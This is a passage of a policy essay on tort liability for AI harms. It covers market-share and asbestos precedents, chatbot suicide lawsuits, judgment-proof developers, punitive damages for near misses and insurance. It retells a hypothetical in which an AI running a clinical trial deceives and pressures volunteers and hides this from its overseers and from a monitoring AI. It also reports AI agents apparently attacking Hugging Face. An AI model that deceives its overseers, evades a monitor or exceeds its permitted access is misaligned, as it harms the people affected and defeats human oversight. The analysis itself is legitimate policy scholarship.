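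The same problem arose on a much larger scale with DES, a synthetic estrogen that companies sold between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years later, when it was often impossible to find out who had made their mothers' pills. About 200 companies had made DES, and they kept no records of the patients who took it.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled four to three that a daughter could sue a group of companies that had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills her mother took. One manufacturer had already left the case by showing that it did not start making DES until after the daughter was born.

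Under this rule, a company with 30% of the market owes $300,000 of a $1 million judgment. It pays too much when another company made the pills and too little when it made them, but over thousands of cases its payments should roughly match the harm it caused. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. That can happen in any single case, so the rule makes sense only for harms that recur often enough for the errors to cancel out.

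Market-share liability worked for DES because every company used the same formula, which made the products interchangeable. A company with 30% of sales therefore created about 30% of the risk. The illness could also be traced to the drug. The court cited estimates that 30% to 90% of the exposed daughters had a precancerous condition called adenosis.

AI harms rarely meet these conditions. Chatbots differ in their training and safeguards, so a developer with 30% of users might be responsible for 5% of the dangerous answers or for 60%. Fraud, suicide and hacking existed before AI, and someone who loses their savings to a well-written scam email usually can't show that a model wrote it.

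Market shares could be useful where several companies host copies of the same open model. If one company's copy produced a harmful output and the records that would show whose it was no longer exist, a court could reasonably divide the damages by each company's share of the traffic. The court would still have to decide whether hosting the model made the companies liable at all.

In *Sindell* the court also considered holding a whole industry liable for following an inadequate safety standard. A federal court had accepted that idea in a 1972 case about blasting caps that had injured 13 children. The six defendants made up nearly the entire American blasting cap industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The California court refused to extend the idea to 200 drug companies whose standards came largely from the government.

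Because frontier AI has few leading developers, the blasting-cap case may be a closer precedent than DES if those developers adopt a shared testing standard that proves inadequate. But the children in that case still had to show that one of the defendants had probably made the caps. AI defendants could argue that the harm came from an open or foreign model.

The Supreme Court of California took a different approach to asbestos in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997). Charles Rutherford worked at a naval shipyard for 40 years and died of lung cancer in 1988, after smoking about a pack a day for at least 30 years. More than 165 companies had made or supplied asbestos products, some far more toxic than others. The court decided that asbestos plaintiffs had to show only that a defendant's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor contributing to the risk of cancer.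 They did not have to identify the fibers that started the disease, and they did not need to rely on market shares or a reversed burden of proof.

The jury assigned 1.2% of the fault to Owens-Illinois, 2.5% to Rutherford for smoking, and the rest to other asbestos companies and employers. Owens-Illinois still had to pay about $179,000 of the family's $558,510 in damages, because California divides only noneconomic damages strictly by fault. An AI developer found only slightly at fault could similarly have to pay a large share of the damages.

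The asbestos approach suits chatbots better than market-share liability does, since it allows for differences between products and for injuries with several causes. If someone talked to three chatbots before hurting himself, his family could try to show that each one contributed. But Rutherford's family had former coworkers who described the asbestos dust he worked in and the defendant's product at the shipyard, and medical experts who testified that the risk of cancer rose with the dose. Chat logs are better evidence of exposure than decades-old memories, but research on how chatbot use affects the risk of self-harm is much less developed than asbestos research was by 1997.

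### What a chat log can prove

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case that depends on chat logs. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself and gave him detailed instructions.

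Adam clearly used OpenAI's product, and the logs record what it told him, but the parties disagree about whether it caused his death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI blames Adam's misuse of the service and accuses his parents of quoting the chats selectively. The company says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI is therefore using the logs in its defense, but they are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

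Earlier suicidal thoughts would not necessarily defeat the claim, just as smoking did not defeat the Rutherfords'. A jury could decide that both his condition and the chatbot were substantial factors in his death, or that he would have died anyway. Details in a chat log can strongly affect that decision. A log in which a teenager writes that he is about to tell his mother and the chatbot talks him out of it is much better evidence than the average suicide rate among users.

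No ruling on causation appears to be close. In February 2026 a judge coordinated the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the court was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

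Coordination may still help the plaintiffs prove their cases. They can share internal documents, and similar conversations with different users would suggest that a model's behavior came from its design rather than from one person's unusual prompts. But 50 lawsuits can't show how much ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide, because they leave out everyone who used it without harm and anyone it may have helped.

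### When the injured person is a stranger

Harm to customers can reduce what a developer earns even if nobody sues. Suppose a chatbot would be worth $20 a month to its users if it made no mistakes, but they expect its bad tax advice to cost them $3 a month. They will pay at most $17, so the developer gains by fixing the advice. If the chatbot's mistakes instead cost strangers $3 a month for each user, users will still pay up to $20. News coverage of the harm may drive some customers away, but that pressure is weaker and less reliable.

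The price falls only if customers notice the harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the harms alleged in the complaints eight American states filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, include damage to users' critical thinking. A user could suffer that kind of damage for years without connecting it to a chatbot.

People who weren't using the model face an extra step in proving causation because any harm it does them usually comes through another person's actions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Their estates sued OpenAI separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, reasoning that whether the model caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide,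 according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

OpenAI has emphasized that extra step in cases about mass shootings. In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it is not liable for a user's criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The argument is fairly strong if the chatbot only repeated what the attacker could have found in any library book, since the attack would probably have happened anyway. It is much weaker if the chatbot encouraged him or helped him plan.

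Lawsuits over a Canadian mass shooting concern what OpenAI should have done with what it knew. OpenAI says it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible violent threats, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while OpenAI would have to pick out real threats among hundreds of millions of users. A duty that applied only after OpenAI's staff had reviewed an account would be much easier to meet, but it would also give the company a reason to review fewer accounts.

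People harmed by someone else's use of AI may not know that AI played a part. Police investigating a killing may find the attacker's chats, but few investigators will search a suspect's chatbot account over a stolen $400. One woman did know enough to go to court. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep her ex-boyfriend's account suspended for several weeks, after she alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

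### When the developer holds the records

AI agents that break into computers usually leave records, but the victim may have only some of them. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack on Hugging Face that ran from July 11 to July 13 that year. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face knew about the break-in first, but OpenAI had the records that tied it to particular agents. If OpenAI had not checked those records, or had not shared the result, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

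Other victims may not learn that an AI system carried out the attack. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI was involved in a cyberattack or wrote the malware.

In the California case *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient injured while unconscious during surgery could not know which of the doctors and nurses had been careless, so the court required them to explain what had happened. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers is in a similar position, and a court could require it to produce the agent's records or lose the case. This would help only victims who already had good reason to suspect one developer, because it would be unreasonable to make every AI company account for every break-in.

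Plaintiffs can use a developer's disclosures against it in court. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. This is the disincentive to investigate and disclose that Ramakrishnan described.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

A criminal can run an open-weight model on his own computer, where neither the developer nor anyone else logs its use. Several people may have altered the model before it reached him. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, call this the "many-hands problem" and say the models' opacity adds to it. Even if the original developer is a well-known company, a victim can't sue it without first showing that the criminal used its model.

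Small losses are hard to recover even when everyone knows the cause. If an AI billing tool overcharges two million people by $30 each, the damage totals $60 million, but none of those people will hire a lawyer to recover $30. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, can solve this if the company's records show who lost what. In October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data. Class actions suit that kind of uniform practice better than fraud, where each victim received a different message.

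State governments can sue over some harms that no individual could prove. In their complaints, the eight states mainly argue that OpenAI called its products safe without good reason. That claim depends on what the company told the public and what it knew, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular injury. Such lawsuits could deter false assurances about safety, but a developer that made no such assurances would have less to fear.

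Weil wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance but agrees that it can't reach everything. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he doubts that misinformation or election interference would often lead to a successful claim. If thousands of false posts shift an election slightly, every citizen could complain, but a court could not easily put a monetary value on anyone's injury. He adds that governments are often immune from lawsuits, and that a foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country can ignore a judgment there. Treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments could help with foreign developers.

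Competition between developers creates another gap in liability. In Weil's example, a leading developer publishes details of its model and training, which helps slower rivals catch up. Other leading developers may then move faster and take less care. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first developer pay for the resulting harm. He is probably right, because anyone who builds a better product also puts pressure on competitors, and publishing technical details can help safety researchers.

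Liability still restrains the race to some extent, since a developer that rushes out a dangerous model has to pay for the accidents it causes. But if three developers each cut their safety testing from twelve weeks to four, they increase the risk to everyone, and no one has a reason to sue until something goes wrong. Developers also invest too little in safety research, because competitors can use a good technique without paying the developer that discovered it. Weil suggests addressing this with prizes and public subsidies rather than liability.

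### What logging and reporting rules could add

Some of these gaps exist only because nobody has to keep or share the right records. Lawmakers could require developers and deployers to log what their agents do on other people's systems, keep the logs for several years, and notify anyone their agents appear to have harmed. The customer who lost his place in the Australian fitness class could then learn whose agent had taken it. Incident reports could also help people like him, but only if they are public, as the FDA's hidden database of injury reports showed.

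A logging rule also needs a penalty for missing logs, or a developer could escape liability by deleting them. When logs are missing, a court could presume that the developer's agent caused the harm unless the developer proved otherwise, as in the case of the two hunters. A proposed EU directive on AI liability also contained presumptions of causation. The California court excused DES makers for having no patient records, partly because they had no direct contact with patients. That reason would not excuse a developer that handles every request on its own servers.

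The main drawback is the loss of privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and the eight states already object to how much data OpenAI collects, particularly from children. Logging only an agent's actions on outside computers would expose much less of its user's private life than storing every conversation. This narrower rule would cover break-ins and unauthorized payments but would do little for families like the Raines if the user had deleted his chats.

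Even perfect logs can't show what would have happened without the AI. Developers are best placed to find out, because they can give a new safeguard to a random half of their users a few weeks before everyone else. If serious crises then occurred at a rate of 10 per 100,000 among users with the safeguard and 15 per 100,000 among those without it, a court would have the numbers it needs for proportional liability. But these results would be evidence against the developer's earlier product, so few developers are likely to publish them unless the law requires it.

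## What happens to incentives when the loss exceeds what the developer can pay?

Even with perfect evidence, a victim can't collect more than the developer has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how that limit affects a company's incentives before an accident happens.

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does L of damage. The total expected cost to society is

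x + p(x)L.

Suppose a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes a loss of L. The total expected cost, x + p(x)L, is lowest when the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected damage. But a company with assets of y can't lose more than y. If y is less than L, a strictly liable company that cares only about its average profit will minimize x + p(x)y instead, and will spend too little on care.

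### A precaution the developer would decline

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion a year, so it is worth its cost. But if the developer's owners could lose at most $100 billion, the precaution would reduce their own expected loss by only $0.5 billion a year, and they would decline it.

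Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, taking care only makes the company less likely to owe damages. The table shows how this works in the example, assuming that a court would expect the precaution as part of reasonable care.

| Who bears the cost | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Stake above which the developer takes it |
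|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 billion | $7 billion | |
| Developer under strict liability | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $400 billion |
| Developer under negligence | $1 billion | $2 billion | $200 billion |

A developer with $300 billion at stake would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, while a developer with $100 billion at stake would not take it under either rule. The first case is a difficulty for Weil, who favors strict liability for frontier AI. He can reply that courts will require only well-established precautions, so negligence would give a developer no reason to invent a new one.

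Limited assets also affect the decision to release a model. Suppose a release would earn the developer $3 billion a year and cause $10 billion in expected damage, but the developer's expected liability is only $1 billion because its assets are limited. The developer would release the model. A negligence rule would not correct this, since a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for the remaining damage. A law that shielded developers from claims over mass-casualty events would remove even the $1 billion in expected liability.

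The example leaves out motives other than money. The people who run a frontier lab would have to live through the catastrophe too, so some of them might spend the $2 billion anyway, though they would find that harder if their competitors didn't do the same.

Shavell reviews several remedies and finds a weakness in each. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude companies that could pay for the risk they create, even if they couldn't pay for the worst outcome. In the example, a developer able to pay $10 billion a year for its risk would still fail a $1 trillion asset test. Criminal penalties could influence managers who otherwise risk only the company's money, but imprisonment is costly for society. Lawmakers could also make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make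 companies more careful when insurers can observe their care, and less careful when they can't.

### What Texas drillers did when they had to post bonds

Oil and gas drilling is a real-world test of Shavell's theory because many producers are too small to pay for the damage they can do. In Texas, four-fifths of producers earned less than about $1.05 million a year. Such a company could pump a well dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to seal it.

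In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, a third party's guarantee to cover cleanup if the producer can't pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on a company's safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs. A small driller with a bad record therefore had to start paying for risks it had left to others.

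*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) reports that, as a result, small companies produced less and did much less environmental damage, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

The timing of the law helped Boomhower isolate its effect. The bond requirement began in March 2002 and applied to each company when it next renewed its annual license. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. For a year, he could compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that did not yet need them.

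Normally about 10% of producers left the industry each year. The bonding requirement raised that rate by five to seven percentage points, almost entirely because more small companies left. Of the smallest fifth, 28.3% left in the first year of the requirement, compared with 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth went from 7.0% to 7.1%. Among the smallest four-fifths, output fell by about 5% when a company became bonded. License renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output.

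Boomhower also reports, in an online appendix, that companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unsealed wells a month in total before the requirement and about three a month after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%, and the number of blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

The 69% is the least certain of these figures. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compared statewide totals before and after the law passed, and something else might have changed at the same time. He found that the other rules Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. When he used Louisiana as a comparison group, the estimated drop was 51%. He did have company records for violations, which clearly declined among small drillers and did not change meaningfully among large ones. We would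 expect this pattern if only the small drillers had been judgment-proof.

Part of the improvement came from companies closing rather than becoming more careful. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. People who fear a chilling effect could point to those closures, but Boomhower concludes that the lost production was already expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

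Bonds work only if they are large enough. GAO, the federal audit office, found that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too small to pay to clean up all the wells they covered. Sealing one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

Companies can also sell a liability to someone who will never pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman show in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells change hands often and are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar wells, but its owner is less likely to seal it. An AI developer could similarly sell its riskiest product to a company with few assets.

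### What polluters did when courts protected their parent companies

A developer might not need a buyer, because it could put the risky business in a subsidiary. A parent company is generally not responsible for its subsidiary's debts, so it can usually lose no more than it invested in the subsidiary.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured what happens when that protection becomes stronger. They studied the federal Superfund law, which makes owners and operators of toxic sites pay for the cleanup. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, and some cost far more. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

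Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's polluted site. Courts in seven circuits held the parent responsible if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some of those circuits if it merely could have. Courts in the other circuits almost never held the parent responsible. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court adopted the narrower view, under which a parent pays only if it operated the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

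The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in about half the country and changed little in the other half. Akey and Appel compared factories in the two halves from 1994 to 2003, using a difference-in-differences design. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 factories each. They compared factories that had the same parent, and factories that used the same chemicals, so a change that affected all of a parent's factories or all users of a chemical should not distort the result.

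Over the five years after the ruling, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They had cut back on prevention. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution became 15% to 17% less common, while cheaper measures such as better record-keeping continued as before. Output and employment did not change measurably, so higher production does not explain the increase. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that were already less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory predicts.

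Investors seem to have recognized that the protection was valuable. Share prices of the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% more than expected around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

The effect on pollution is modest, but the legal change was also modest because it mattered only if a subsidiary became insolvent. One weakness of the study is that the factories reported their own emissions, although false reports carry penalties. Another is that the government may have pursued fewer claims against companies close to insolvency because it could no longer collect from their parent companies. Some factories may therefore have been responding to weaker enforcement as well as to the ruling.

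### Why these studies are closer to catastrophic AI risk

The drilling and pollution studies measure the judgment-proof problem much more directly than the device and aircraft studies do. The device study follows leading companies, which could usually pay what they owed. The aircraft act ended liability for planes whose makers could no longer improve them. In Texas and after *Bestfoods*, the law changed how much of a large loss a company could leave to other people while it still controlled the risk. Most of those people were also strangers, such as neighbors with a contaminated well, rather than customers.

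For ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, a frontier developer can resemble the large drillers, which could already pay for their accidents and hardly changed after the law. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, it can resemble the small drillers, because it could not pay for the damage. A good record on everyday safety is therefore only weak evidence of how much a developer will spend to prevent a catastrophe.

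The size of the effects probably doesn't transfer to AI. Texas had thousands of producers and years of records on spills and blowouts, so insurers could tell a good driller from a bad one. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. A polluting factory does its damage gradually, so inspectors can catch it early. The worst AI accident might be the first serious one, which would leave insurers and regulators with no earlier accidents to learn from.

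The studies support two rules for AI that don't depend on the exact numbers. Lawmakers who want developers to take large risks seriously should make parent companies liable for subsidiaries that train or run dangerous models. They should also watch for sales of risky systems to companies that couldn't pay for an accident. Both rules would only let courts reach more of a developer's existing wealth, so they would not help if the loss were larger than the whole corporate group could pay.

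### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) addresses this problem by proposing that developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. They would owe punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. A court can collect those damages because the company is still solvent and the courts are still working.

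Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

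The size of the award depends heavily on the 0.2% estimate. If the jury had settled on 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten, and Weil calls estimating these risks a "formidable epistemic challenge". He points out that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, before they can decide how strict to be. A jury would make its estimate later, after seeing how a particular system had failed, and would therefore know more.

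That reply is fair, but damages this large would give developers another reason not to study their own risks. If writing down an estimate of 0.2% could cost a company $2 billion, its lawyers would advise against it.

The award also has to reflect how often a release that creates such a risk leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. An award of $2 billion makes the developer bear the full risk only if every such release does. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay only $200 million per release, so the award would have to be $20 billion. If one in 100 does, it would have to be $200 billion. A developer with $100 billion couldn't pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

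Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. The attack on Hugging Face, which was far from a catastrophe, suggests that at least some warnings do come before a catastrophe. But a jury would still have had to decide what larger disaster the attack warned of, how likely it had been, and how much it would have cost, and could not have settled any of this from the break-in alone.

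### Legal limits on the damages

American courts award punitive damages only when a defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil expects that plaintiffs will be unable to prove either in most AI cases. He would allow punitive damages after ordinary negligence, or even when the developer had been careful, and he argues that state courts could make this change if legislatures didn't.

The Constitution is a greater obstacle because neither a state court nor a legislature can change it. Courts have held that a punitive award far larger than the compensation can violate the defendant's right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In the clinical trial case, punitive damages would be $2 billion, or 200 times the compensation. A limit of nine times would reduce them to $90 million,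 which is 4.5% of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

Weil notes that some precedents allow higher multiples, and the nine-to-one figure is not an absolute rule. His best argument is that the damages would charge the company for a risk it imposed on other people, much as a pollution tax does, rather than punish it. If judges accepted that, lawmakers might do better to charge developers directly and avoid the law of punitive damages. But Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to run, because it is very unclear how much any one decision by a developer adds to the risk.

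Paying $20 million to someone who suffered $100,000 of harm also looks odd, even if the total is right. Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. That would make the awards easier to defend politically and give plaintiffs less reason to look for near misses.

### Hiding the warning instead of removing the danger

Near-miss damages give developers a reason to prevent near misses, which is not quite the same as preventing catastrophes. Suppose the developer from the earlier example has a 20% chance each year of a near miss, and a court would award $50 billion for each one. The expected damages are $10 billion a year, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe. If the $2 billion precaution halves the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe, it now saves the developer more than $5 billion, so the developer takes it.

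Suppose engineers find a cheap filter that catches the embarrassing small failures. It cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 2% but leaves the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. The developer's expected punitive damages fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. The $2 billion precaution would now save only $0.5 billion in punitive damages, on top of the $0.5 billion it saved at the start, so the developer declines it again. A court could try to correct this by awarding more for each near miss, but it would have to award $500 billion each time, five times what the developer has. The filter would also remove most of the warnings that might have alerted everyone else to the danger.

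In an online discussion of his paper, Weil agreed that companies could have strong incentives to get rid of warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. In the clinical trial case, the obvious remedy would be to train a system that doesn't deceive its overseers, which would presumably help against catastrophes too.

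The condition makes sense, but a court would have to know which remedies reduce catastrophic risk, and safety researchers often disagree about that. The condition also doesn't prevent concealment, because a developer that expects a $50 billion award has a strong reason to settle quickly and require the victims to keep quiet. A strict duty to report incidents would help, as long as developers feared the penalty for hiding an incident more than the damages they might owe after disclosing it.

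### Making rivals pay the rest

Under another proposal, shared residual liability, the developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it ran out of money, and the other frontier developers would cover the rest. The aim is to give each developer a financial reason to watch the others.

Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one causes a $300 billion loss. It pays its own $100 billion, and the other four pay $50 billion each. If the loss is $1 trillion, all five pay everything they have and half the loss is still unpaid.

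Even so, sharing could get the $2 billion precaution funded. The five companies together have $500 billion at stake, so the precaution is worth $2.5 billion a year to them. The developer that creates the risk gains only $0.5 billion of that, but each of the other four gains the same amount. Those four could contribute $375 million each to cover the remaining $1.5 billion and still gain more than they paid. They might also refuse to share computers or safety research with a reckless rival, or report it to the government.

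Shavell expects that holding someone other than the injurer liable will reduce risk to the extent that they can control what the injurer does. A parent company can dismiss a subsidiary's managers, but a competitor can't, and it may not even know which experiments the others are running. The pollution study is therefore good evidence for making parent companies pay but only weak evidence for making competitors pay.

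The monitoring would be effective only if developers opened their work to each other, and each would worry about giving away trade secrets. Regular meetings about what each company may safely release could also turn into an agreement to release less and charge more, which competition law exists to prevent. Each developer would be tempted to let the others pay for the precaution, though this may be manageable with only four developers, since they would all know who had refused.

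The plan would also be unfair to careful developers, and possibly dangerous. One company's accident could bankrupt all five, including those with the best safety teams. A new developer with few assets would add risk to the group but almost no money, so the established companies would have a good argument for keeping newcomers out. Foreign developers might not take part. Lawmakers could prevent the chain of bankruptcies by limiting each rival's share to, say, $20 billion, but the group would then have $180 billion at stake over an accident at any one company, and the precaution would be worth only $0.9 billion to the group.

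### Tort law as the centerpiece or the gap-filler

Some scholars therefore conclude that tort law should have a smaller role. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses what tort law can do before and after governments regulate frontier AI. According to Weil, the paper argues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until that regulation exists, because tort law can't deal adequately with very large harms, may develop too slowly, and won't restrain a developer that underestimates its own risk.

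Weil wants the reverse, with liability at the center and regulation filling the gaps. He argues that developers understand their models better than any agency does, so they can find the cheapest way to reduce a risk if they have to pay for the harm. A regulator can require established safety practices, but a developer that expected to be liable would probably follow most of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, and Weil doubts that regulation can push companies to discover how, though he thinks the prospect of large damages might.

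He accepts parts of the other side's case. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, so that developers don't have to wait for years of court decisions. For developers that are too optimistic about their own models, he would require liability insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. He also thinks some direct regulation may be necessary, for example to help developers defend against hackers working for a foreign government. He warns that liability would begin to break down if a government nationalized AI development. He still advocated this framework in a Harvard talk in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

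The $2 billion precaution shows when regulation does better than liability alone. The precaution would save society $5 billion a year if it worked, but it would cost $2 billion either way. Requiring it is therefore worthwhile on average if it has more than a 40% chance of working. A developer with $100 billion at stake wouldn't take the precaution even if it were certain to work. The regulator can be wrong more than half the time and still do better than the developer, which may have much better information but has too little reason to use it.

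Regulation loses that advantage when losses are smaller. If the worst accident would cost $50 billion, the same developer could pay for all of it, so it would weigh the full damage against the cost of prevention. A regulator that knew less than the developer would mostly hinder that decision. This suggests using liability for accidents a developer can pay for, and relying more on regulation the further the possible loss exceeds the developer's assets.

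Weil's near-miss damages would in theory let liability cover the large losses too, but only if warnings are frequent, juries can estimate tiny probabilities, developers don't hide incidents, and courts read the Constitution generously. In the example of the $2 billion precaution, regulation needs only an agency whose choice has a better than 40% chance of working, which seems easier to achieve. But as Shavell notes, regulation has little effect on the decision to release, because a company that obeys every rule doesn't pay for the remaining risk. That is a good reason to keep liability alongside regulation, even for the largest risks.

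Two years after co-writing the gap-filler article, Ramakrishnan now goes further and argues that frontier AI urgently needs regulation that acts before harm occurs. Under this regulation, government bodies or neutral outside experts would have the power to investigate developers' models and reduce the risks. Liability makes developers more reluctant to look for dangers in their models, but outside investigators could still look for them.

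However, a company's inability to pay can also weaken regulation. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes mining and drilling companies whose cleanup obligations are so large that enforcing the law could force them to liquidate. Regulators decline to act, apparently because they fear taxpayers would be left with the abandoned mines and wells.

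For the largest risks, the power to delay a model's release is more useful to a regulator than the power to punish the developer afterwards. Stopping a release leaves no damage to repair. Once hospitals, banks and government agencies depended on the model, the regulator might hesitate to shut it down or bankrupt its developer. Fines would also be of limited use by then, because a developer can't pay fines or damages that exceed its assets.

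## Can the largest AI losses be insured?

Insurance could supply money that a developer doesn't have, and an insurer that expects to pay for an accident has its own reason to prevent it. Both benefits depend on insurers being willing to sell enough cover, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has warned investors that they might not be. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

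### What insurers need

To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. It also needs losses to fall mostly on different customers at different times, and it needs a limit on what it could owe at once.

AI does badly on all of these. A September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, lists losses so far from false or misleading AI output. They include 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada and $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of company executives. An insurer can't work out an average claim from a handful of cases with such different losses.

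The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI in 2025 against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. AI failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one. In its report, CSIS consistently names two of the failures, the maximum possible loss and customers knowing more about their own risk than the insurer does, but gives two different answers for the third. That knowledge gap matters because companies with the riskiest uses of AI will be the most eager to buy cover, and the insurer can't easily tell which ones they are.

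Insurers need losses to be independent of one another. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It will pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers will have one in a typical year, and the total will exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve on top of its premiums.

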